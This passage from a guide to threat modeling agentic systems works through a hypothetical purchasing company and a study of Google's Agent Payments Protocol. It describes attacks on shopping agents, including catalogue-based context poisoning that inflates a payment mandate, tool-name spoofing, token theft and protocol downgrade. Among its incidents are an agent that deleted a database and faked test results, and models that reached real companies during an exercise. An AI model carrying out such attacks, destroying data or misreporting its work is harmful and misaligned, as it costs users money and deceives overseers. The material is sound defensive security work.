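Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to study accidents of this kind. She and William Young adapted it to security under the name STPA-Sec. It treats harm as a failure of control rather than a failure of a part, and it has four main steps:

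1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls whom, with commands going one way and feedback the other.
3. For each command, called a control action, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how that could happen, with or without an attacker.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the purchasing system has four main control actions: H's approvals, O's tasks, B's payment orders and A's grades. That gives 16 questions. The table lists answers to eight of them.

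| How the action is unsafe | B's payment order | A's grade for a skill |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | A supplier stops deliveries over an unpaid bill | A sound skill disappears from the library |
| It happens when it should not | B pays for an order that H has cancelled | A rewards a skill that skips price comparisons |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | B pays before anyone has checked the goods | A grades a purchase before faults come to light |
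| It stops too soon or goes on too long | B keeps renewing a subscription nobody uses | An old grade keeps a skill in use after prices change |

The fourth step often reveals that a controller is working from outdated information, as O was with the printer paper. The company needs a number for each purchase, which O repeats when it reassigns the task, so that P can refuse to pay for the same purchase twice. The unique number on each payment order stops someone from resending that order, but it would not prevent the second payment here because B would give its second order a new number.

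Analysts can also compare a company's own system with published scenarios. Agentic Threat Modeling describes several trading agents that each react to the market and together crash a price by accident. In another scenario, an expense agent goes straight from collecting data to approving a claim because its software allows steps out of order. Bishop Fox describes a travel agent that gets the day and month right but books a flight for a later year because it is cheaper. These are plausible scenarios rather than incidents, so they help an analyst think of failures but don't show how common those failures are.

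An attacker can sometimes cause the same failures on purpose. For example, if S stalls mid-order, B's report to O will be late, and O may assign the order again. For each accident found in this pass, the analyst should therefore ask whether an outsider would profit from it and could make it more likely.

STPA-Sec cannot replace the search for routes, because its diagram contains only the commands the designers intended. In the purchasing system, 16 flows carry text that an agent might treat as a command, and most of them were never meant to control anything.

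### Common mistakes

Many mistakes are visible in the finished list, so a colleague who had no part in the analysis can look for them. In each of Mbaka and Tuma's two groups of students, at least one team listed many categories without descriptions or assumptions, despite repeated warnings during training. The students also often matched tampering threats with the wrong kind of element, though more experienced people make other mistakes.

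| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Listing categories instead of threats | An entry reads "B, tampering" with no action or harm |
| Putting a threat on the wrong element | A tampering threat appears under an outside party |
| Trusting everything inside the company | The only reason given for most internal flows is "internal" |
| Leaving out a process | Data moves from M to K, though no agent or program carries it |
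| Drawing no trust boundaries | Every flow looks equally safe |
| Following every consequence inside one cell | One entry runs to a page and repeats threats from other cells |
| Relying on a prompt as a defence | The entry says that B "has instructions not to" do something |
| Stopping after the first pass | No threat on the list involves more than one flow |
| Looking only for attackers | Every entry begins with "someone" |
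| Scoring risks without defining the scale | Nobody can explain why one threat scores 6 and another 7 |

In his 2026 paper, Shostack describes a recent case in which a student in one of his classes called an AI-made diagram "pretty good" although it had no boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter. In his 2008 paper, he criticises numerical scores that have no defined scale, because they make a guess look like a calculation. He also warns against telling people to "think like an attacker", which was meaningless to many engineers, and compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

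A short list of threats under one category may mean that the reviewer missed some, or that the category has few cells. The students in both experiments found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than other kinds, which Mbaka and Tuma think may reflect a poor understanding of how such attacks work. In the purchasing system, only 9 of the 100 cells are for repudiation and 4 for elevation of privilege, compared with 26 for tampering. The reviewer should check that each of those 13 cells has an answer, starting with B's elevation-of-privilege cell, which should include the threat of a supplier talking B into a purchase.

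## A published enumeration from start to finish: the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is Google's standard for letting an AI agent buy things on a user's behalf. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. That August, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) listed 48 threats to AP2, scored them, demonstrated the worst ones and compared the list with another method's output. The study therefore covers most of the steps in an enumeration.

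### What the signatures cover

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and pays. The merchant sells the goods, the credential provider releases the means of payment, and the payment processor settles the transaction. The trusted surface is a screen that shows users what they are approving, and it must not use a language model.

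A mandate is a signed record of what the user has allowed. The checkout mandate shows the merchant which purchase the user approved, and the payment mandate shows the other parties that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed offer, so nobody can attach an approved payment to a different cart. The user can either stay to approve the finished cart or sign "open" mandates with limits, such as one camera for at most $50, before leaving. With open mandates, the agent later signs the final mandates within those limits.

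The purchasing company's payment service, P, has no such record of H's approval. AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to verify the mandates. But it doesn't specify how the shopping agent decides what to put in a mandate. Product pages, tool results and other agents' messages influence that decision, and no mandate covers them. A purchase can therefore have valid signatures and still not be what the user wanted. Mandates would not have stopped B from buying three years' supply of toner, since B had a genuine task and stayed within its limit.

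### Phases and architectures

Aviv and colleagues divide a transaction into five phases.

| Phase | What happens | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The parties set up keys, identities and addresses | Someone alters the file that describes a merchant's agent |
| Context | The agent fills the cart and collects prices | Text in a product listing misleads the agent |
| Authorisation | The user or the agent signs the mandates | The screen shows one thing and the signature covers another |
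| Verification and use | The other parties check the mandates and take payment | Someone uses the same mandate twice |
| Retention | The parties keep records for disputes | A deletion rule destroys the evidence |

The phases don't always come in this order. When the user leaves early, they sign the open mandates before the agent fills the cart.

AP2 doesn't prescribe how companies arrange their agents and tools, so the study also describes five deployment architectures:

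| Architecture | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Single agents | Nothing; one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent |
| Separate tools | Each side has its own MCP server |
| Agent teams | Each side divides its work among several agents |
| Marketplace | One visible seller stands in front of hidden ones |
| Shared tools | Both sides use the same MCP server |

To count as new, an arrangement must add shared data, a place where tools run, a trust boundary between roles, or a way for a break-in to reach a different set of roles. It must also expose at least one threat that no earlier architecture exposes. An arrangement that only combines the threats of existing ones is a composition, and the study does not count it separately. This rule keeps the list short but is slightly circular, because an analyst has to know the threats before deciding which architectures to search for them.

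The rule also applies to each threat separately. One of the study's demonstrations needs both a team of agents and an MCP server, so neither "agent teams" nor "separate tools" alone would allow the whole attack. A company that checked those two architectures separately would list every step but could still miss the path that connects the steps.

### From 18,480 combinations to 48 threats

The study describes each threat by its actor, surface, capability, architecture and goal. For example, a merchant (actor) who controls a tool's results (capability) puts misleading terms into the MCP channel (surface) of a shared server (architecture) so that the user's mandate allows too much (goal).

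The four actors are the user, the merchant, the developer or operator, and an outside attacker. The eleven surfaces are seven roles and systems, two communication channels, the signed records, and outside knowledge such as product catalogues. Fourteen access capabilities cover keys, mandates, channels and running software. Four more capabilities concern what the attacker knows, which can make an attack easier but is not enough to carry one out. The six goals are an unauthorised payment, a manipulated mandate, an authorisation used beyond its limits, a leak, a false denial and a blocked payment.

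Leaving out the knowledge capabilities, these allow

4 × 11 × 14 × 5 × 6 = 18,480

combinations. Some are easy to rule out. Three of the five architectures have no MCP channel, which removes 1,008 combinations. The study also marks 10 of the 56 pairings of actor and access capability as not typical. Removing those as well leaves 14,352, so these two rules account for less than a quarter of the total.

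The remaining combinations drop out for less mechanical reasons. A combination may pair a capability with a surface it does not affect, or a surface with a goal it does not serve. The study also assumes that the cryptography works, that developers follow AP2's rules for it and that the trusted surface has no language model to mislead. One threat can also cover many combinations. Context poisoning, in which misleading text influences the agent before anyone signs, counts once even though the text can arrive through a catalogue, a message, a document store or a tool. For these reasons, the 48 threats are not 0.26 per cent of all possible threats.

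Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO's seven layers to find threats and then described each threat by its five parts, rather than working through the 18,480 combinations. The purchasing company wrote an answer in each of its 100 STRIDE cells, but this study does not give a reason for each unused combination, so a reader can't tell which ones are impossible and which ones nobody considered.

The study then groups the threats into five families by which part of the protocol fails first. For instance, a poisoned tool result may both mislead one agent and leak another's data, but it belongs with the threats that manipulate meaning because the first failure is that the misleading text makes the mandate differ from the user's wishes. This rule puts each threat in one family, which most of the general catalogues do not do.

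### Scoring the threats

The study scores threats with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), version 0.5. It starts from a base score out of 10 under CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws. It then marks ten agentic factors, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The final score is

AIVSS = (base score + factor total) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

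The study sets threat maturity to 0.97, the value for attacks that someone has demonstrated but criminals have not yet used. It sets mitigation to 1, which means no defences. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

Context poisoning has a base score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, so it gets

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

which is high. Mandate replay, in which an attacker reuses a valid authorisation, has a base score of 8.9. With a single agent its factor total is 4.0 and it scores 6.3. With a team, several agents can use the same authorisation at once, which adds a full point for interaction between agents and raises the score to 6.7. Both scores are medium. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to reuse open mandates in this way, but a hostile agent can ignore that rule, so the parties that verify mandates also need to track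 what they have already accepted.

Eight of the 48 threats score high in at least one architecture, and none is critical. But the averaging has an odd effect. A flaw with a base score of 9.5 and no agentic factors gets

(9.5 + 0) / 2 × 0.97 = 4.6

and falls from critical to medium. Even a perfect 10 would get only 4.9. OWASP gives a similar example, in which an attacker plants code in a software library and takes over every computer that runs it. The base score of 9.3 becomes 5.0. OWASP defended this result at the time because the agent's abilities do little to make the attack worse. That is true, but the attacker still controls the computer.

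The problem may affect the study's results. Theft of a signing key is one of the 48 threats but not one of the eight rated high, although a thief with the user's key can sign mandates in the user's name. Two of the ten factors apply only to attacks that depend on a model's choices or on an agent changing itself. Key theft normally involves neither, so averaging probably lowered its score.

OWASP had already dropped the average. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, as announced by Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In the new version, the agentic factors can only add to the base score:

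AIVSS = (base score + (10 − base score) × factor total / 10 × threat maturity) × mitigation

The table shows the results of both formulas for the same inputs. The results for version 0.8 are approximate because that version also replaces one of the ten factors.

| Case | Base score | Factor total | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, high | 9.4, critical |
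| Replay, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, medium | 9.3, critical |
| Replay, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7, medium | 9.4, critical |
| Malicious library | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0, medium | 9.4, critical |
| Flaw with no agentic factors | 9.5 | 0 | 4.6, medium | 9.5, critical |

The new formula no longer hides serious ordinary flaws, but it does little to distinguish one threat from another. OWASP rates seven of its ten example risks critical and the other three high. It also warns that scores within one band should be treated as equal, so a team has seven risks tied for first priority.

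*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), which compares four protocols including MCP and A2A, uses a simpler method. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 3, multiplies them, and uses the product only to choose a band: 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. An ordinary flaw with high likelihood and high impact is therefore still rated high. The purchasing company could use these bands, or it could keep the base score and the factor total separate and look at any threat where either is high.

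### Five demonstrations

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to attack, so they built a test system covering all five architectures. Their five demonstrations include all eight high-scoring threats.

In the most elaborate one, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. One agent in the shopping team should object if a mandate allows more than the user asked for, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept differences that seem justified. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. The merchant's tool then returns a price range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, so the shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees the higher limit described as headroom and approves it, and the merchant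 charges $80 for the same camera.

Every signature in the attack is valid. The attack requires a weakened prompt, which the merchant may find by luck, and a user who approves a higher limit than they asked for. The remedy is for ordinary software to compare the mandate with the limit the user originally asked for and reject anything above it, whatever reason the merchant gives.

The other four demonstrations are simpler:

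| Attack | How it works | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Confused roles | A competitor's tool has nearly the same name as a real one and collects transaction numbers, which the competitor uses to call the credential provider's tools | Tie each tool name to one server and check the caller's role |
| Stolen tokens | A merchant on a shared platform requests a payment token that belongs to a rival's customer | Store the merchant's identity with each token and check it |
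| Downgrade | A false address differs from the real one by a single character and moves the purchase to the older, weaker version of AP2 | Require an exact match and refuse the older version |
| False risk data | A thief with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent that reports an extra identity check as already done | Accept risk data only with a signature from an authorised source |

The stolen-token, downgrade and false-risk-data attacks exploit missing checks in ordinary software and do not require anyone to fool a language model. A careful analyst could find these missing checks with STRIDE. The study gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

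### Testing the list against STRIDE-GPT

To test the catalogue, Aviv and colleagues used STRIDE-GPT, a program that generates STRIDE threats with a language model. They ran it once for each architecture, giving it a description of AP2 that left out MAESTRO's terms and their own list. It produced 124 threats. A second model then judged how well these covered each of the 48 threats in the catalogue, and the researchers checked every match.

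| Family | What fails | Full match | Partial match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The mandate's meaning | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing | Who signed or approved | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | Software and identities | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State binding | The link between an approval and its use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability | The evidence | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
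| All | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48 threats at least partly (66.7 per cent), but only 19 fully (39.6 per cent). It did best on spoofing, a STRIDE category, and worst on accountability, even though STRIDE also has a category for repudiation. The students in the earlier STRIDE experiments had the same weakness.

The true overlap could be larger than two thirds, because the researchers did not review the judge's 16 "no match" verdicts. Two outside specialists reviewed those 16 threats and eventually agreed that all were valid and distinct from the matched ones. But they were asked to check whether the threats belonged in the catalogue, not whether STRIDE-GPT had missed them.

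Each of the 124 threats STRIDE-GPT generated matched at least one entry in the catalogue. This is some evidence that the catalogue is complete, but it is limited. Both analyses used the same description of the transaction and its security properties, so an omission there could affect both. A broad entry can also match many generated threats. STRIDE-GPT ran only once per architecture, and a second run might have produced threats that the catalogue lacks.

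### Eight raters and a scanner

A single rater had assigned the study's scores, so eight other people from universities and industry rated 25 of the threats. Each rated the same five threats and one of two further sets of ten. They filled in the CVSS questions and the ten factors without calculating a score. The scores calculated from their answers fell in the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5 per cent.

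Two statistics that adjust for chance agreement differ. Gwet's AC2 is 0.984, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.963 to 1. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.802, with an interval from 0.520 to 0.978. The lower end of that interval is well below 0.61, the benchmark the researchers had chosen for AC2.

The formula also makes it fairly easy for raters to agree on a band. A full point on one factor changes the score by only 0.485, so a threat that scores 5.5 would need three more factor points to be rated high. Two raters can therefore disagree on several factors and still reach the same band. Their agreement suggests that people can apply the questions consistently, but it doesn't justify using an average, because all eight raters could agree and still rate a critical flaw as medium.

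The researchers also built a three-layer scanner that looks for the catalogue's threats in an AP2 system. The first layer checks code and settings, the second uses a language model to compare the rules that different roles follow, and the third attacks a test copy. They tested the scanner on 18 weaknesses planted in four of the architectures, running each configuration five times.

| Layers in use | Average number found, out of 18 |
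|---|---|
| Code and settings only | 10 |
| Comparison of roles only | 7.2 |
| Test attacks only | 3.2 |
| All three | 14 |

Each layer was needed because it found at least one weakness that the others always missed. Even together, the layers missed context poisoning in a team of agents, although they found it in the marketplace and with shared tools. The experiment did not measure false alarms, and the same people planted the weaknesses and wrote the scanner.

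### Using the method on other systems

The purchasing company could adopt the rule for architectures to decide when a change needs a fresh analysis. A second mail reader identical to R would probably not need one. But if B and a supplier's agent started using the same tool server, the supplier would gain a new way to influence B, and the company should go through its list again. The company could also add to each written threat who could cause the failure and what access they would need, because its current labels record only what fails and for how long.

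Other parts of the study depend on AP2 having a written specification, with five fixed roles, prescribed messages and rules for checking them. The researchers derived eight security requirements from it and asked how each might fail. The purchasing company has only its own diagram to start from, which may be wrong, and its agents can save code that starts a new agent.

AP2's agents also learn very little in this analysis. One threat involves hostile content in an agent's long-running memory, and others cover instructions that weaken during a long conversation or change between software releases. No threat involves a skill library or a grade that decides which skills survive. The five-part description doesn't record the delay between an attack and its harm, and the phases follow a single transaction. The toner supplier's e-mail, which took six weeks to affect a purchase and later became a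 skill, would therefore look much like an attack that worked immediately. For a system that learns, the company should keep its persistence label alongside the study's five parts.

The test system also limits the findings. The researchers chose its checks, so a commercial AP2 service might block some of these attacks or have weaknesses that theirs lacked. They also left out the card networks and banks, whose fraud controls might catch a bad payment after AP2 has approved it.

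## Checking what the list has missed

The purchasing company now has a list of threats and must decide whether it is good enough to act on. Nobody can prove the list is complete, because the possible threats depend on what attackers want, on how the agents will react to text that nobody has written yet, and on a diagram that may be wrong.

Proof is possible for narrower questions. Tuma (2021), in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, reports that formal analysis can give some guarantees of completeness but needs a diagram with more precise security information than usual. The purchasing company might prove that P's software refuses every payment to an unconfirmed account, but not that this is the only rule P needs.

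*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports that threat analysis has no "definition of done", so practitioners keep going back over the same material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important. The company would do better to measure how much of a reference list its own list covers, how far separate analysts agree, and how many unlisted threats turn up later in tests or incidents.

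### How much trained people miss

Researchers judge analysts by precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of threats on a reference list that the analyst found. Recall therefore measures the analyst's coverage.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a digital newspaper system over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version without security controls. Two experts checked each team's report against the roughly 60 entries in Microsoft's published threat trees that applied to the system. A team needed only one example of each entry. On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36 per cent of the applicable entries.

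Even that average overstates how well the typical team did. One team found 53 of the 55 entries, while seven of the ten teams found less than a third. The team that found 53 had drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and also reported the most incorrect threats.

The two experts disagreed about fewer than 4 per cent of the 260 reported threats, so judging a written threat seems much easier than thinking of one. A correct threat took an average of 33 minutes of one person's time to find, but teams that put in more hours did not find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that everyone forgot, and suspected that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more, so an analyst's confidence is poor evidence that a list is complete.

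The earlier experiment with 110 students, which compared two ways of applying STRIDE, also measured recall. Tuma reports that teams working by element found 62 per cent of the threats, compared with 49 per cent for teams working by interaction. Unlike the differences in speed and precision, this one was statistically significant. But the interaction teams drew larger diagrams on average, so they may have had more threats to find. The result is a modest reason to prefer working by element. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall in the later replication, so it cannot confirm this result.

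| Experiment | Reference list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | About 60 entries from published threat trees | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | The same trees, for a system with login and access controls | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma, by element | A separate list for each team's diagram, about 23 threats | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma, by interaction | A separate list for each team's diagram, about 23 threats | 60% | 49% |
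| Mbaka and Tuma, by element | One list for all teams | 40% | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | One list for all teams | 43% | Not measured |

The researchers built each of the later reference lists around a team's own diagram, so a part the team forgot to draw probably didn't count as a miss. The rise from 36 to 62 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the second group of students was better. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should say which list it was measured against and where that list came from.

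There is less evidence from professionals. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from the assets and follows scenarios through the diagram. The two approaches produced the same number of threats in the same time, but people using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one. Security expertise had only a small effect. The study observed just 15 people, in four teams at two automotive companies, so the factor of two is uncertain.

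### What a reviewer can and cannot see

In companies, a colleague often reviews the finished list with the diagram at hand. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real and fabricated threats. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, the data-flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they told the two apart, although they considered it useful.

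Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, got a more favourable result with a different task. They asked 24 master's students to find security mechanisms and other properties in an application's source code. Correctness rose by 41 per cent when students also had a data-flow diagram with links to the code. Those who reported using the links were much better at giving evidence for their answers. A diagram may therefore help people find things in code but add little when they judge a written threat and already have another drawing.

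Neither experiment required reviewers to find missing threats. A reviewer who approves every entry on the purchasing company's list has checked its precision but learned almost nothing about its recall, the share of real threats that the list includes.

A reviewer should spend more time on the entries that rule something out. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) found that analysts differ widely in the assumptions they make and use them mostly to exclude threats. The purchasing company's reviewer should therefore start with the cells the analyst marked "not applicable", such as tampering with O-A.

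### Three AI-aware methods on one real system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested newer methods on a system from a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' e-mails and attachments and writes market reports for them, so part of it resembles the purchasing company's mail reader, R. It has ten processes (three using language models), seven stores, 27 flows and two outside parties.

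A literature search produced 337 papers. The researchers narrowed these to eight and chose three methods:

- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** lists STRIDE threats for data, models, processes and their environment.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on data sets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds AI components such as prompts to the diagram and draws on outside catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS. It is the only one of the three with its own software.

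They applied each method to four AI-aided processes and the flows into and out of them. That number doesn't quite match the paper's count of three language-model processes. They then compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a general list of language-model risks. Nine of its ten categories applied.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
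| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three methods found poisoning, and two found prompt injection. None found supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency (giving a model more freedom or wider permissions than its task needs). Both matter to the purchasing company, because B uses outside tools and holds a payment key. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that the methods have no symbols for third-party components such as software libraries, so nothing in the diagram prompts an analyst to ask about them.

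Combining the methods would not have helped. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI cover the same four categories, and the third method adds none.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven questions and gave every method its lowest score for threats involving people. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". So a team can learn something useful from a method that misses more than half of a nine-item list. The seven had only read a report of the results and had not applied the methods themselves, so their scores are first impressions. The researchers also had to decide which threats matched which OWASP category, and they studied a single system, so another case might produce a different table.

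### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Comparing two separate lists gives a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of those reappear in a second catch.

Suppose two analysts examine the purchasing system without talking to each other. The first finds 24 correct threats and the second finds 30, with 18 on both lists. Together they have 24 + 30 − 18 = 36 distinct threats. The second analyst found 18 of the first one's 24, or 75 per cent. If that analyst also found 75 per cent of everything else, the 30 threats are 75 per cent of the total, which is

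24 × 30 / 18 = 40

That leaves about 4 threats that neither analyst found.

Small changes in how the team matches threats can change the estimate. If the team decides that two of the 18 matches are really different threats, the lists share only 16, the estimated total rises to 45 and the number unseen rises to 7. Incorrect threats also distort the estimate, because two people seldom invent the same one. The team should settle the matches and remove the incorrect threats before calculating.

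A more serious problem is that some threats are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the system has 60 threats, and each analyst has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones and a 20 per cent chance of finding each of 40 obscure ones. On average, each will list 26 threats and they will share about 18, which gives an estimate of 38. They will have found about 34 between them, so they will believe that about 4 are left, when the true number is about 26.

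Shared training or a shared checklist makes this worse, because both analysts then overlook the same things. In an extreme example from the industrial case study, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the same four categories. The formula therefore gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, an estimate of no missing categories, although OWASP's list has five more. Running one AI model twice is likely to cause a similar error, since the two lists may differ in wording but omit the same things.

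If the analysts instead divide the system between them, they will find few of the same threats and the estimate will be too high. The purchasing company should have both analysts examine the whole system. It should choose people with different backgrounds and perhaps have one use STRIDE and the other use attack trees. It should still treat the estimate of 4 unseen threats as a likely minimum.

### Lists written by language models

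A language model can write a threat list in minutes, which makes it attractive as another analyst. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield for organisations that lack specialists. It combines STRIDE and MITRE ATT&CK with current data on known vulnerabilities and attacks. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 from 15 expert case studies. The generated threats were easier to read and similar in meaning to the experts' threats, and AegisShield linked 85.4 per cent of threats to ATT&CK techniques.

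None of these results measures recall. Generated threats can resemble the experts' threats on the whole while omitting the worst one. A link to ATT&CK shows that a threat looks like a known attack on computer networks, but the skill that B learned from its toner purchase may have no counterpart in ATT&CK. STRIDE-GPT's result on the payment protocol, where it at least partly found 66.7 per cent of the listed threats, comes closer to measuring recall.

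Such figures also go out of date quickly. Mbaka and Tuma chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for their 2024 experiment, and current models are far more capable. But a better model still depends on the information it receives. If that information omits the fact that R can reach B directly over the network, the model's output on that point will be a guess.

Beyer warns that models fill such gaps with plausible but unsupported assumptions about a system's design. They also tend to produce generic threat lists and elegant but unrealistic attack trees, and to leave out people and suppliers. Beyer's method, TRACE, therefore treats a model's output as a set of candidates. Every threat must link to a component, flow, role or boundary. If a claim has no source, the reviewer deletes it, rewrites it as an assumption or records it as an open question. A senior reviewer also approves the system description before anyone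 generates threats from it. Beyer has not yet tested TRACE in a controlled study, and reviewers may still trust the output too readily.

The main benefit of a model for the purchasing company is that it can propose many threats, several for each of the 100 STRIDE cells, including the tedious ones that people tend to skip. The analysts should finish their own lists first so that the model's suggestions don't influence them.

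### Attacking the running system

A red team tests the system itself, so it can discover that the diagram is wrong. It can also find attacks that combine several small weaknesses or depend on a tired human approver, which is how Microsoft's testers got past some approval controls.

The testers should begin without seeing the company's list, or they will mostly confirm what is on it. If they get ten different attacks to work and the list includes seven, it covers 70 per cent of the attacks this team could find in the time it had. For each of the other three, the company should work out which step of the enumeration ought to have caught it. In a second round, the testers can read the list and try the threats the company ruled out. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an agent may respond differently the next time.

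Fuzzing uses a program to send a system large numbers of altered inputs and watch for failures. It can find inputs that no person would think of, such as an attachment name that crashes R or a garbled reply that sends B and O into a loop. A crash is easy to recognise, but an agent can fail while everything appears to work, so someone has to define failure in a form that a program can check. The company's rule that B must never pay an account that no human has confirmed is suitable, because a program can compare each payment order with the list of confirmed accounts.

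Suppose the company sends 1,000 randomly altered supplier e-mails to a test copy and none leads to a forbidden payment. If such e-mails really caused one 0.3 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent trials would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent for e-mails like these. An attacker doesn't write e-mails at random, though, and may need only one to succeed. Fuzzing will also miss slow attacks if the program clears M and K after every message. Some tests should therefore send a sequence of messages without clearing either store, to catch attacks like the toner supplier's.

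### Replaying past incidents

The company can also take published incidents and check whether its list would have included each one. This takes little effort and can expose assumptions that have already failed elsewhere.

| Incident | Question for the purchasing company | What its list might lack |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail tool Postmark MCP secretly copied messages to an attacker | Which outside tools can read B's offers to suppliers? | A threat from the maker of a tool that the company has approved |
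| Replit's coding agent deleted a database and produced false test results | Could B hide a mistake in its report to O? | A false report with no attacker behind it |
| Claude models in a security exercise reached real companies | Could a test copy of B reach the real payment service? | The whole test environment |

The last question is the most useful here. The company drew the system it uses every day, so its diagram leaves out the test copy of B. If that copy uses the real payment key, 1,000 fuzzing trials could spend real money. Two analysts working carefully from the same diagram would both have missed this risk.

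A match should be specific. A "supply-chain attack" entry on the company's list covers the Postmark case only if it names a tool, the data the tool can read and the harm that would follow. Published incidents are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice and publish each one. Attacks that take months to show an effect, or that look like ordinary bad purchases, are probably under-represented.

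### When to stop

Switching to a different kind of check when the current one stops producing results makes more sense than stopping after a fixed number of hours or threats. The students who worked longer didn't find more threats, and a team can reach a target number of threats by splitting entries. The company should set its stopping criteria before it starts, so that it doesn't choose them to fit a deadline.

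| Check | What it is best placed to find | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Second analyst | Threats that the first overlooked in the same diagram | The estimate leaves no more than a tenth of the threats unseen |
| Published catalogues | Kinds of threat that nobody in the company has met | Every entry has a match or a written reason for leaving it out |
| Language model | Tedious variants across many cells | A different model adds nothing that needs a new control |
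| Red team | Working combinations of weaknesses, including human ones | An agreed number of days brings nothing that needs a new control |
| Fuzzing | Strange inputs and unexpected loops | An agreed number of trials on each incoming flow breaks no rule |
| Past incidents | Assumptions that have failed elsewhere | Every incident on an agreed list has a specific match or a written reason for leaving it out |

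The company could then stop when every cell and route has a written answer and the last two checks, of different kinds, have found nothing that needs a new control. At least one of those checks should use the running system, because checks on paper all depend on the same diagram. A small company may not be able to afford all six checks, but a second analyst, a review of past incidents and a short red-team exercise would be a reasonable minimum, since they are unlikely to miss all the same things.

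The rule is based on the number of new controls, not new threats, because there are always more threats to find. Another route by which a false account number could reach B belongs on the list, but if P already refuses unconfirmed accounts, that route needs no new control and need not delay the company. A test copy of B that can spend real money does need a new control, so the work continues if the company finds one.

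When the company stops checking, it should record what none of the checks covered. For example, if the red team had two weeks, nobody has tested for an attack that takes six. The manager who accepts the list should explicitly accept that gap. Since the list probably still misses a few threats, some controls should work even against attacks nobody predicted. A daily limit on B's spending, enforced by P, would reduce the loss from a false bank account, a persuasive supplier or a threat that isn't on the list.

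## Keeping the list current while agents learn

The purchasing company's list describes its system as it was when the analysts finished. Ordinary software stays the same until a developer releases a new version, which is a natural time to review the list. The purchasing agents change their own system while they work, so a new attack surface can appear without a release.

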